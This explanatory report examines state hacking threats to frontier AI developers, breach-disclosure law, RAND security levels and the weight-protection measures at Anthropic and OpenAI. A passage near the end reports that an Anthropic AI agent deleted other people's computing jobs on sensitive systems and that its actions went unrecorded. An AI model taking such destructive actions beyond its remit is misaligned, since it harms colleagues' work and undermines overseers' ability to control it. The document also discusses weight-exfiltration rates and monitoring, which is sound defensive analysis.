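Google reached a similar conclusion early in the year. In a report summarised by Paganini (2026) in *Google*, the company said that state-backed groups had not breached frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. It said private companies and researchers had instead tried to extract its technology by querying its models. Google knows its own systems best and would not necessarily know about a theft at OpenAI or Anthropic.

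More recent news has been about weak defences. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) covers a report that neither company has enough protection against state hackers. Caixin's *Anthropic和Open AI同日发声关注AI安全 Anthropic暂停新模型训练至少六周* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its model weights better. Neither article reports a theft. A company might strengthen its defences because it has lost something or, equally, because its next model would be more dangerous if stolen.

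Distillation may have reduced the need to steal weights. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that the six Chinese companies they accused made millions of requests to American models and so saved time and money developing their own. A distilled model is not a copy of the original and will usually be worse at some things, but a developer that can learn so much through ordinary accounts has less reason to ask a spy agency for help.

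### Why silence is weak evidence

If hackers had stolen a leading model's weights, the public might not know yet. Even among the intrusions that companies did discover, many lasted for months:

| Intrusion | Time before discovery | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2019–20 | Almost two years | FireEye, a customer |
| Victims of BRICKSTORM, reported in 2025 | 393 days on average | Varied or unpublished |
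| F5, 2025 | At least 12 months, according to unnamed sources | Unclear |
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise's mail, 2023 | About seven months | Someone the company would not name |
| Microsoft's own mail, 2023–24 | Up to seven weeks | Microsoft |
| Mail opened with Microsoft's signing key, 2023 | About a month, perhaps longer | The State Department, a customer |

An intrusion that began on 7 November 2025 and went undetected for the average time in the BRICKSTORM cases would have been discovered on 5 December 2026. The real average is probably longer, because the figure excludes intrusions that are still undiscovered.

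The longest delays in detection may also be the most relevant to AI developers, because the hackers at SolarWinds and F5 were in systems where engineers develop products, and AI developers keep their weights in much the same kind of system. One exception was Microsoft, which noticed within a few weeks that hackers were looking at its source code in 2020.

Outsiders were often the first to notice an intrusion, in two cases because the hackers had gone on to break into the outsiders' own systems or email. But copying model weights does not disturb any customer, so the developer would probably have to detect the theft on its own or hear about it from an intelligence agency that had been watching the thieves.

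Companies do not always announce a breach when they discover it. F5 waited more than two months to disclose its breach, and the public learned of OpenAI's forum breach about 15 months after the company's staff did. Even after a breach becomes public, the victim may be unable to say what it lost.

There are some reasons to think a theft of weights would have become public. The weights of a leading model fill very large files, so sending them out of a network should be easier to spot than copying a few emails, although patient hackers can send a large file in small pieces. When American officials accused Chinese developers of taking American technology in September 2026, they wrote about distillation and did not mention a theft of weights. They might have kept quiet to protect a source, but the omission still makes it somewhat less likely that they knew of a theft by one of those companies.

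It is weaker evidence about a spy agency that kept the weights for its own use. If a Chinese company released a model built from stolen weights, the developer could compare that model with its own. The developer would have no released model to examine if an agency ran the stolen one only on its own computers, for example to look for software flaws.

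## What must companies disclose, and what followed from these breaches?

A developer that discovered a theft of its weights might not have to tell the public. Whether the public learns of an intrusion often depends on luck or on someone's choice to reveal it. Google decided to announce Operation Aurora, US prosecutors charged the Yahoo hackers, Edward Snowden leaked the NSA's documents, and two anonymous sources told a newspaper about a break-in that OpenAI had not made public.

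American law requires companies to disclose breaches mainly in two situations. Every state requires companies to tell people when someone steals certain personal data about them, such as bank account details. Publicly traded companies must also tell investors about serious breaches. A stolen training method fits neither category well, because it contains no personal data and its loss may never appear in the company's financial statements.

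### The four-day rule

The SEC (2023) adopted a rule in July 2023 that requires listed companies to report "material" cyber incidents on a public form, the 8-K. In American securities law, an incident is roughly "material" if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The rule took effect for most companies on 18 December 2023, according to Paul, Weiss' *SEC Staff Clarifies Form 8-K Reporting Requirements for Cyber Incidents* (2024).

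A listed company must report a material incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, not of finding the hackers. It must make that decision "without unreasonable delay", according to the rule quoted by Cooley (2023). Suppose that Tarnfield, the invented AI developer, had listed its shares. It notices "Calendar Sync" on Monday 1 June, spends over a week working out what the hackers reached, and decides on Thursday 11 June that investors would care. Its report is due on Wednesday 17 June. If it decides that investors would not care, no report is due.

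A company that lacks some of the required details must say so, then amend its report within four business days of obtaining them, according to an instruction quoted in *SEC Corporation Finance Chief Addresses Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents* (Gerding, 2024).

A company can delay its report if the US Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The initial delay can last up to 30 days, and Gibson Dunn (2023) gives the normal maximum as 60 days. F5 delayed its 2025 announcement at the Justice Department's request.

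The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Landmark SEC Rule Requires Cybersecurity Risk and Incident Disclosures* calls the rule unique among cyber reporting regulations because the reports soon become public. It also raises the objection that victims normally keep quiet until they have removed the hackers, who can also read an 8-K. Opponents have petitioned the SEC to rescind the reporting requirement, according to the SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025), and the finance industry was still seeking changes to the disclosure rules in SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026).

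### How Microsoft applied it

Microsoft detected Midnight Blizzard in its email on Friday 12 January 2024 and reported the break-in the following Friday. Because Monday was a public holiday, the report came four business days after detection, sooner than the rule required. Microsoft reported the break-in under the form's heading "Material Cybersecurity Incidents", but wrote that it had not materially affected the company's operations and that the company had not yet determined whether it was likely to materially affect its finances.

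On 8 March, Microsoft filed a *Form 8-K/A* amending its report to mention source code and internal systems. It still reported no material effect on its operations and said it had not determined that a material effect on its finances was likely. It said only that it had seen the new activity "in recent weeks", so outsiders cannot tell how quickly it updated investors. It is also unclear whether the four-day deadline for amendments applied, since Microsoft had never judged the incident material.

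Microsoft's assurance in January that there was no evidence of access to source code or AI systems appeared in a blog post attached to the main report. Microsoft "furnished" the post rather than "filed" it, and a section of US securities law that makes companies liable for misleading statements covers only filed documents. Microsoft's only public assurance about its AI systems therefore had somewhat less legal force behind it than the main report, although general rules against fraud still apply to the post.

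Microsoft's uncertainty about materiality was typical. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Staff Issues Guidance for Reporting Cybersecurity Incidents* (2024) counted 26 reports under the new rule by mid-May 2024, fewer than five of which said the incident had been found material. Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC division responsible for company filings, then urged companies to use the rule's section of the form only for material incidents and to report others elsewhere on the form. This should make the important reports easier to spot. It also clarifies that reporting an immaterial break-in is voluntary. Much of what the public knows about Midnight Blizzard's intrusion at Microsoft comes from reports the company may not have been required to make.

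### What the rule leaves out

The rule does not cover companies without listed shares. OpenAI had none in 2023, so the rule would not have required it to disclose its forum breach even if the rule had already been in force. The rule would apply to a developer that later sells shares to the public.

The materiality requirement leaves the larger gap in disclosure of espionage. A spy agency that reads diplomats' email or studies login code does not take away the victim's customers, and a company as large as Microsoft can absorb the cost of the investigation. The same theft might be material for a small developer whose whole value lies in one model. But that developer would still have its weights and methods after they were copied, and the financial harm would depend on what the thief did next. A company could therefore conclude in good faith that a theft of great interest to governments is not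 material to its shareholders.

### What AI laws add

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents include unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

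That condition excludes almost any theft a spy agency would be likely to commit. If an agency used a stolen model to search for software flaws, the developer would have to report the theft only after learning of an injury and tracing it to the stolen copy.

Another part of the definition covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which can mean more than a billion dollars of lost property. A theft by human hackers would not count, even though a leading model might be worth that much, because the harm has to come from a frontier model doing something specified, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. An analysis for the California State Assembly adds that a fall in a company's share price is not damage to property.

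The public would learn little even about a reportable theft. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, though officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary that omits names and anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or security.

SB 53 may still affect disclosure indirectly. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they protect unreleased model weights, and must not make materially false statements about whether they follow their own plan. These rules don't require them to announce a theft, but repeating claims they knew a theft had disproved would be risky.

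New York's RAISE Act originally went further. According to the National Law Review, the version the governor signed in December 2025 required developers to report thefts of model weights that showed an increased risk of serious harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The amended version in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses California's definition, so developers don't have to report a theft unless it results in death or injury. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) confirms that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and large developers that fail to report face penalties of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

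The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, defined by the harm they cause, to the European Commission's AI Office. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act also covers serious security breaches, such as the theft of model weights, which signatories should normally report within five days. Neither the Act nor the code requires developers to tell the public.

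| Rules | Theft of weights | Theft of research | Who gets the report | Would the public know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC rule | If the company is listed and judges it material | Same test | Investors | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Only if it causes death or injury | No | Office of Emergency Services | Only from yearly summaries without names |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Only if it causes death or injury | No | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Only from yearly summaries without names, starting in 2028 |
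| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, for those who have signed the code | Not mentioned specifically | AI Office | Not necessarily |

A bill in the US Congress would remove the requirement that someone be hurt. Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a draft dated 22 July, counts any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, puts the deadline for notifying the federal government at 72 hours. The bill's four kinds of incident do not include stolen research either, although that is the only kind of loss a leading AI developer is publicly known to have suffered. One difficulty with covering research is that the law would have to define which documents and conversations count, whereas theft of weights is fairly easy to define.

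### The case against SolarWinds

The SEC also punishes companies for misleading investors, whether or not the companies had a duty to report a particular break-in. On 30 October 2023 it sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, for fraud and poor internal controls. The SEC had never before charged anyone in that role over cybersecurity.

The SEC (2023) relied heavily on the company's own documents. In 2018 an engineer warned colleagues, including Brown, that the remote access set-up was "not very secure", and that an intruder could "basically do whatever without us detecting it until it's too late". Brown wrote that year that the state of security left the company's critical assets "very vulnerable". The SEC alleged that the company meanwhile told investors only about generic and hypothetical risks.

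In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds* (Downes, Friedlander and colleagues, 2024) explains the ruling. The writers' law firm had argued against part of the SEC's case on behalf of business groups, so they were not neutral, but they quote the judge at length.

The SEC had argued that weak passwords and access rules broke a law on "internal accounting controls", because source code is a company asset. The judge said this reading would let the SEC regulate "the selection of padlocks for storage sheds". He also found nothing misleading in SolarWinds' first reports of the attack, issued two days after the company learned of it. He said they "captured the big picture", and the share price fell by more than 16 per cent on the day they were issued.

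The judge's reasoning about earlier warnings matters more for other state intrusions. In 2020, two customers reported security incidents that later turned out to be part of the campaign. The SEC argued that SolarWinds should have updated its warnings to investors, but the judge held that a company's disclosures must be assessed by what it knew at the time, and SolarWinds had not yet connected the two incidents. This seems fair to the company, but it also means that hackers can delay disclosure to investors by making their break-ins look unrelated.

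The one SEC claim that survived concerned a "Security Statement" that SolarWinds had published on its website, describing strict limits on employees' access and a proper password policy. According to the SEC, the company had granted administrator access almost indiscriminately, and a researcher had warned it that the password to one of its servers, "solarwinds123", was publicly available.

The two sides told the court in July 2025 that they had reached a settlement in principle. The SEC (2025) instead dropped the case on 20 November "in the exercise of its discretion", before any court had decided whether the Security Statement was false. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the dismissal agreement does not address what had changed. Under the SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025), the SEC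 cannot bring the same claims again, and SolarWinds and Brown gave up any right to recover their legal costs.

### Penalties for other victims

The SEC had more success against the four technology companies that had played down their own break-ins by the SolarWinds hackers. They settled in October 2024 without admitting or denying its findings. The Record's *Four cyber companies fined for SolarWinds disclosure failures* gives the details:

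| Company | Penalty | What the SEC objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4 million | Described break-ins as hypothetical after hackers had got in twice and taken gigabytes of data |
| Avaya | $1 million | Mentioned a "limited number" of emails but not 145 other files |
| Check Point | $995,000 | Described the incident only in generic terms |
| Mimecast | $990,000 | Did not disclose what kind of code the hackers took, or how many encrypted passwords they accessed |

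Check Point said it had found no evidence of access to customer data, code or other sensitive information, and that it settled because settling was in its best interest. SEC commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda dissented. According to Fenwick's *The SEC is Cracking Down on Misleading Cybersecurity Disclosure*, they thought the SEC had built its case on details that were not material.

The dissent is more persuasive about Avaya's 145 files than about Unisys, which told investors a break-in was possible when one had already happened. All four companies got into trouble for what they said or left out when they described their risks and break-ins, so the cases may also encourage companies with no duty to report to say nothing.

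### Microsoft's reforms

Microsoft launched its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, after hackers stole its signing key. By the end of that month, Midnight Blizzard was guessing passwords at the company. Microsoft wrote that the resulting break-in showed an urgent need to "move even faster".

The clearest public evidence of results comes from Microsoft, which reported in September 2024 that it had removed 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive tenants. Removing them made sense because Midnight Blizzard had got in through an old test tenant and a forgotten application. But the figures measure work done, and Microsoft did not say how many risky applications were left. A fall in successful break-ins would be better evidence, although outsiders would hear only about those that Microsoft detected and disclosed.

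Microsoft has had at least one setback since. In July 2025, according to Microsoft, Chinese state hackers were among those exploiting flaws in SharePoint servers that customers ran themselves. Updates Microsoft had released earlier that month had not fully fixed the problem. Because this was a product failure rather than a break-in at Microsoft, it is weak evidence of whether the company now protects its own network better.

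### Sanctions, charges and arrests

Governments have mostly used diplomatic and financial measures to punish the states they blame. When the White House attributed the SolarWinds campaign to the SVR in April 2021, it also expelled ten Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions on six Russian technology companies that it accused of supporting the intelligence services' hacking. It was also responding to election interference and other complaints, so it is unclear how much of the punishment was for SolarWinds.

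Criminal charges seldom lead to a trial, because Russia and China do not extradite their own citizens. The five Chinese officers charged in 2014 and the two men charged over Cloud Hopper have apparently never appeared in an American court. Of the four men charged over the Yahoo breach, only Karim Baratov did. He pleaded guilty and received a five-year sentence in 2018. Dmitry Dokuchaev, one of the FSB officers charged in that case, was imprisoned in Russia for treason. No charges seem to be public over the SolarWinds campaign, the stolen Microsoft key or the theft of Microsoft's email.

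Suspects who travel, however, risk arrest. In July 2025 police in Milan arrested Xu Zewei, a Chinese man whom US prosecutors accuse of hacking for China's Ministry of State Security, partly through flaws in Microsoft's Exchange software. An indictment that leads to no arrest can therefore still keep a suspect from leaving their own country, which may matter more to a contractor than to an intelligence officer.

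### The end of the Cyber Safety Review Board

The board that investigated Microsoft's stolen key no longer has any members. On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security removed everyone on its advisory committees, including the board. In a memo, the acting secretary said the reason was "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The order covered every committee, so it is not evidence that the administration objected to the board's findings about Microsoft.

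The board had existed for less than three years. MeriTalk describes it as a partnership between government and private experts, which CISA managed and funded. When its members left, they were still investigating Salt Typhoon, a break-in at American telephone and internet companies that officials blame on China, according to Wikipedia.

*Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025) reports that four Democratic senators asked for the board's return in May 2025. No replacement appears to have been announced by early December 2026. The SEC can still investigate whether a company misled its investors, and prosecutors can still charge hackers, but neither is responsible for explaining publicly how a break-in happened and what would have stopped it.

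## Could AI developers keep out the same attackers today?

Capable state hackers could probably still get into a leading AI developer. In December 2026 the press reported that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic around the middle of a five-step scale, below the levels that should keep out state hackers. But state hackers often use simple methods, many of which a developer can block even if it cannot stop the most skilled attackers.

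### RAND's five levels

The RAND scale from Nevo and colleagues rates a developer by the strongest attacker it can probably keep from stealing its model weights.

| Level | Attackers the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | State hackers in their ordinary operations |
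| SL5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority for them |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much a state is willing to spend on one target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the SL5 attacker as having state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. Even SL5 means only that a developer "could plausibly thwart" such an attacker.

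The RAND study identified 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and estimated how feasible each would be for different attackers, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study. A developer with excellent defences against 37 of them could still lose its weights through the other one.

### Which level would have stopped the known intrusions?

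RAND's levels describe attackers, but a capable attacker can use a simple method, as Midnight Blizzard did when it guessed a password at Microsoft. The levels in this table are rough estimates of the security needed to block each method, not ratings by RAND.

| Way in | Level needed | What would have blocked it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten test account at Microsoft, 2023 | SL2 | A second check at login, or deleting the account |
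| Poisoned Axios library at OpenAI, 2026 | SL2 or SL3 | Waiting a day before installing new packages |
| Acquired company's laptop at Microsoft, 2021 | SL3 | Admitting only devices that the company had checked |
| Microsoft's stolen signing key, 2023 | SL3 to stop its use; unknown for the theft | Retiring the key on time, and rejecting consumer keys for business mail |
| SolarWinds update, 2020 | SL4 | Stopping Orion from contacting unknown internet addresses |

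The SolarWinds update was the hardest to keep out because its valid signature would have got it past a rule allowing only approved software. Customers would have done better to limit what the program could do once installed.

In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of defences that would help against most of these methods. It said it planned to scan code packages before its staff could download them, allow only approved software on employees' computers and require more than one person to authorise access to model weights. It also planned to set out fake model weights as a trap. No employee has a reason to open them, so anyone who does is probably an intruder. Anthropic said many of the defences were already in place.

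The two-person rule still works after a break-in, because a hacker who has taken over one engineer's account would need to deceive a second person or take over their account before reaching the weights. Most of the companies in the table had no comparable obstacle between the hackers' entry point and their target.

### The reviews of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The Jerusalem Post noted that Reuters could not verify the report and that neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment. Neither account gives a rating for Google DeepMind or any other developer, so it is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic are typical.

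Brianna Rosen, a former official of the White House National Security Council who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Rosen considered that far too low to protect against a state like China, and said "We have been warning about this for years". Anne Neuberger, who handled the SolarWinds case at the White House, criticised the gap between what AI developers say about the dangers of AI and what they spend on security. Neuberger thought the developers could do much more and that the government should make them do it.

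Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair criticism of the exact rating, because outside reviewers can miss good defences, some of which Anthropic has reason to keep secret. But they can also miss weaknesses, such as Microsoft's old test tenant, which an outsider would have had little chance of knowing about and Microsoft itself had overlooked. The lack of access therefore makes the rating less certain, but does not show that it is too low.

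### What Anthropic says it cannot stop

Anthropic had already conceded much of the criticism in a risk report of August 2026. The report discusses its security standard for powerful models, called ASL-3. The name resembles RAND's SL3, but Anthropic wrote the standard itself. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the 186-page document, ASL-3 covers criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It excludes two kinds of attacker:

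- sophisticated insiders
- state hackers who combine several new zero-days

Anthropic said that no leading developer, including itself, could stop these attackers. According to Faisal, Anthropic also said that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and that it was investing heavily to improve it. Anthropic knows its own security better than its competitors', so its admission about itself is stronger evidence than its claim about them.

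The exclusion of insiders may help explain a rating just below SL3, since RAND's level covers them. Until May 2025, Anthropic's footnote excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and working for a state. That month, Anthropic changed it to exclude any insider who was either sophisticated or working for a state. Anthropic could therefore fully meet its own standard and still fall short of RAND's.

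The second exclusion is narrower than it sounds. Most state hackers do not need a chain of new zero-days, and the hackers who read Microsoft executives' email in 2023 apparently used none. In its statement, Anthropic does not say how well it would do against a state using ordinary methods. It may be able to stop some of those attacks, but a determined state could try a harder method if a simple one failed.

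The risk report lists ten defences for model weights. Several would address weaknesses that hackers have used elsewhere. Staff log in with physical security keys, so a guessed password alone is not enough to get in. Only authorised devices can connect. People with powerful cloud accounts must verify their identity every hour, so a stolen token for such an account soon stops working. Anthropic blacked out its caveats about six of the ten defences and did not say which six. That denies hackers a list of weak points, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how well the defences work.

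Anthropic expects keeping attackers out to become harder. It is adding data centres run by different providers, some with weaker security than others, and each gives hackers another target. It is also making it harder for rivals to distil its models, by checking customers more strictly and hiding more of the models' reasoning, which gives those rivals more reason to steal the weights instead.

Attackers cannot distill some models because the developer does not sell access to them. The risk report describes one, "Model 2", which is somewhat more capable than Anthropic's public models and is available only to Anthropic staff. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the theft of Model 2 would be "extremely bad" and criticised Anthropic for leaving state hackers out of scope.

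However, a thief may be able to use a model without stealing its weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, including Mythos Preview, which was restricted at the time. They had access for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out and said they had not reached any weights. A developer can revoke this kind of access, unlike a stolen copy of the weights.

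### A test at OpenAI

Researchers from the security company Hacktron AI got into OpenAI's internal systems in under three days. They began on 23 July 2026, and the story became public in September. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that they started from a flaw connected to Discourse, third-party forum software. They got into an employee's ChatGPT account and eventually reached OpenAI's private code on GitHub, with help from Anthropic's Claude.

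The researchers reported the flaws, and OpenAI paid them a $6,500 bug bounty. The company said it had fixed the flaws and cancelled the affected tokens and login sessions.

The test is consistent with a rating near SL3, because the researchers reached code and RAND's scale covers the security of model weights. OpenAI has said that its shared code repository contains no model weights. But a small team with a commercial AI model got further into OpenAI than the 2023 hacker reportedly did. An attacker who meant harm, such as a state, could have used the same route and would have kept the breach secret.

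AI help of this kind also makes it harder for a developer to stay at a given RAND security level. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. If criminal groups can soon do what only state hackers can do now, a developer that stops today's criminal groups will have to improve its security just to stay at SL3.

Developers can use the same models to look for flaws in their own systems. They have an advantage over attackers because they already have the code and can fix the flaws they find. Hacktron's success suggests that OpenAI had not found all the flaws in its systems by July.

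### Why weights are a different kind of target

Unlike source code, model weights can stay in a few guarded places. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, said that developers were increasingly confining weights to data centres, but that some were still on researchers' own computers.

The size of the weights also helps the defender. One of Anthropic's ten defences is a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Suppose the best model at Tarnfield, the invented developer, consists of a trillion numbers of two bytes each, which makes a two-terabyte file. Tarnfield limits the servers that hold it to sending out 10 million bits per second, which is enough for text answers to many customers at once. At that rate, copying out the whole file would take more than 18 days.

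| What the thief copies | Using the whole limit | Using a twentieth of it, to avoid notice |
|---|---|---|
| The full weights (2 terabytes) | 18.5 days | About a year |
| Weights compressed to a quarter of the size | 4.6 days | About three months |
| 25,000 lines of source code (about 1 megabyte) | Less than a second | 16 seconds |

A thief who used the whole limit would crowd out Tarnfield's customers, and somebody would notice. Using a twentieth of it might not attract attention, but the thief would have to stay hidden for about a year. The hackers in the BRICKSTORM cases stayed hidden that long on average. Compressed weights would produce a somewhat worse model but could be stolen within three months. A limit like Tarnfield's therefore gives the company time to catch the thief, but it helps only if the company is monitoring for theft.

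Monitoring is one of the things Anthropic is still working on. It aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for signs of theft or sabotage. Its August risk report describes an incident in which one of its AI agents deleted other people's computing jobs on a group of highly sensitive computers. Anthropic thinks this was a mistake but cannot confirm it, because nobody had been recording what the agent did.

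A theft of weights would be harder to remedy than a theft of code. A company can fix flaws in stolen code and replace exposed passwords before the thief uses them, but stolen weights work immediately. Georgakopoulos (2026), in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic*, points out that the thief would get much of the value of a model that cost billions of dollars to develop, and could run it without the developer's safeguards. The developer cannot disable the copy and can only wait for it to become outdated.

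None of these defences does much to protect algorithmic secrets, which can be short enough to fit within any limit on outgoing data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways to steal such secrets, including overhearing a conversation and glimpsing a screen, and propose a separate scale of five security levels for them. The reviews reported in December used the scale for model weights. A developer could reach SL5 on that scale and still lose research the way OpenAI did in 2023, through a staff forum.

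### Would stronger security slow research?

The strictest defences would slow researchers down. The surest way to protect model weights from hackers on the internet is to keep the weights on a network that isn't connected to it. Researchers there would have to wait for someone to check anything they wanted to bring in, such as a code library or an outside AI tool. In a close race, a developer that worked this way might fall behind one that did not.

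In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive. By October, it had built trial versions and run some of its work in them to measure how much productivity it lost. It has not given a figure, but it plans to start running some models in isolated environments soon. It had put off part of this project to concentrate on general security improvements, most of which it wants to complete by July 2027.

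The argument that security slows research is much weaker for ordinary precautions. Deleting an old test account takes minutes, and waiting a day before installing a new version of a code library seldom delays anyone's work. Those two steps would have blocked two of the five ways in, so the needs of research don't fully explain why a developer is still below SL3.

Meeting SL4 or SL5 slows developers down, but engineers may be able to reduce this effect. Thiergart and colleagues want security standards for AI data centres that disturb researchers' work as little as possible, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes an effort to reach SL5 without giving up productivity or national competitiveness. Both projects are recent, and neither has shown that a leading developer can work at SL5 without losing much speed.

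Developers have begun to spend more on keeping attackers out. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Anthropic decided to delay its next training run by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights, which shows that a developer will sometimes slow down for security.

A company that does this alone still risks losing ground to its competitors. Neuberger's proposal to make stronger security compulsory would remove that risk among American developers, since all of them would slow down together, but it would not bind Chinese developers. A fast developer with weak security may also lose its lead over them, though, because finishing a model sooner means it can be stolen sooner.
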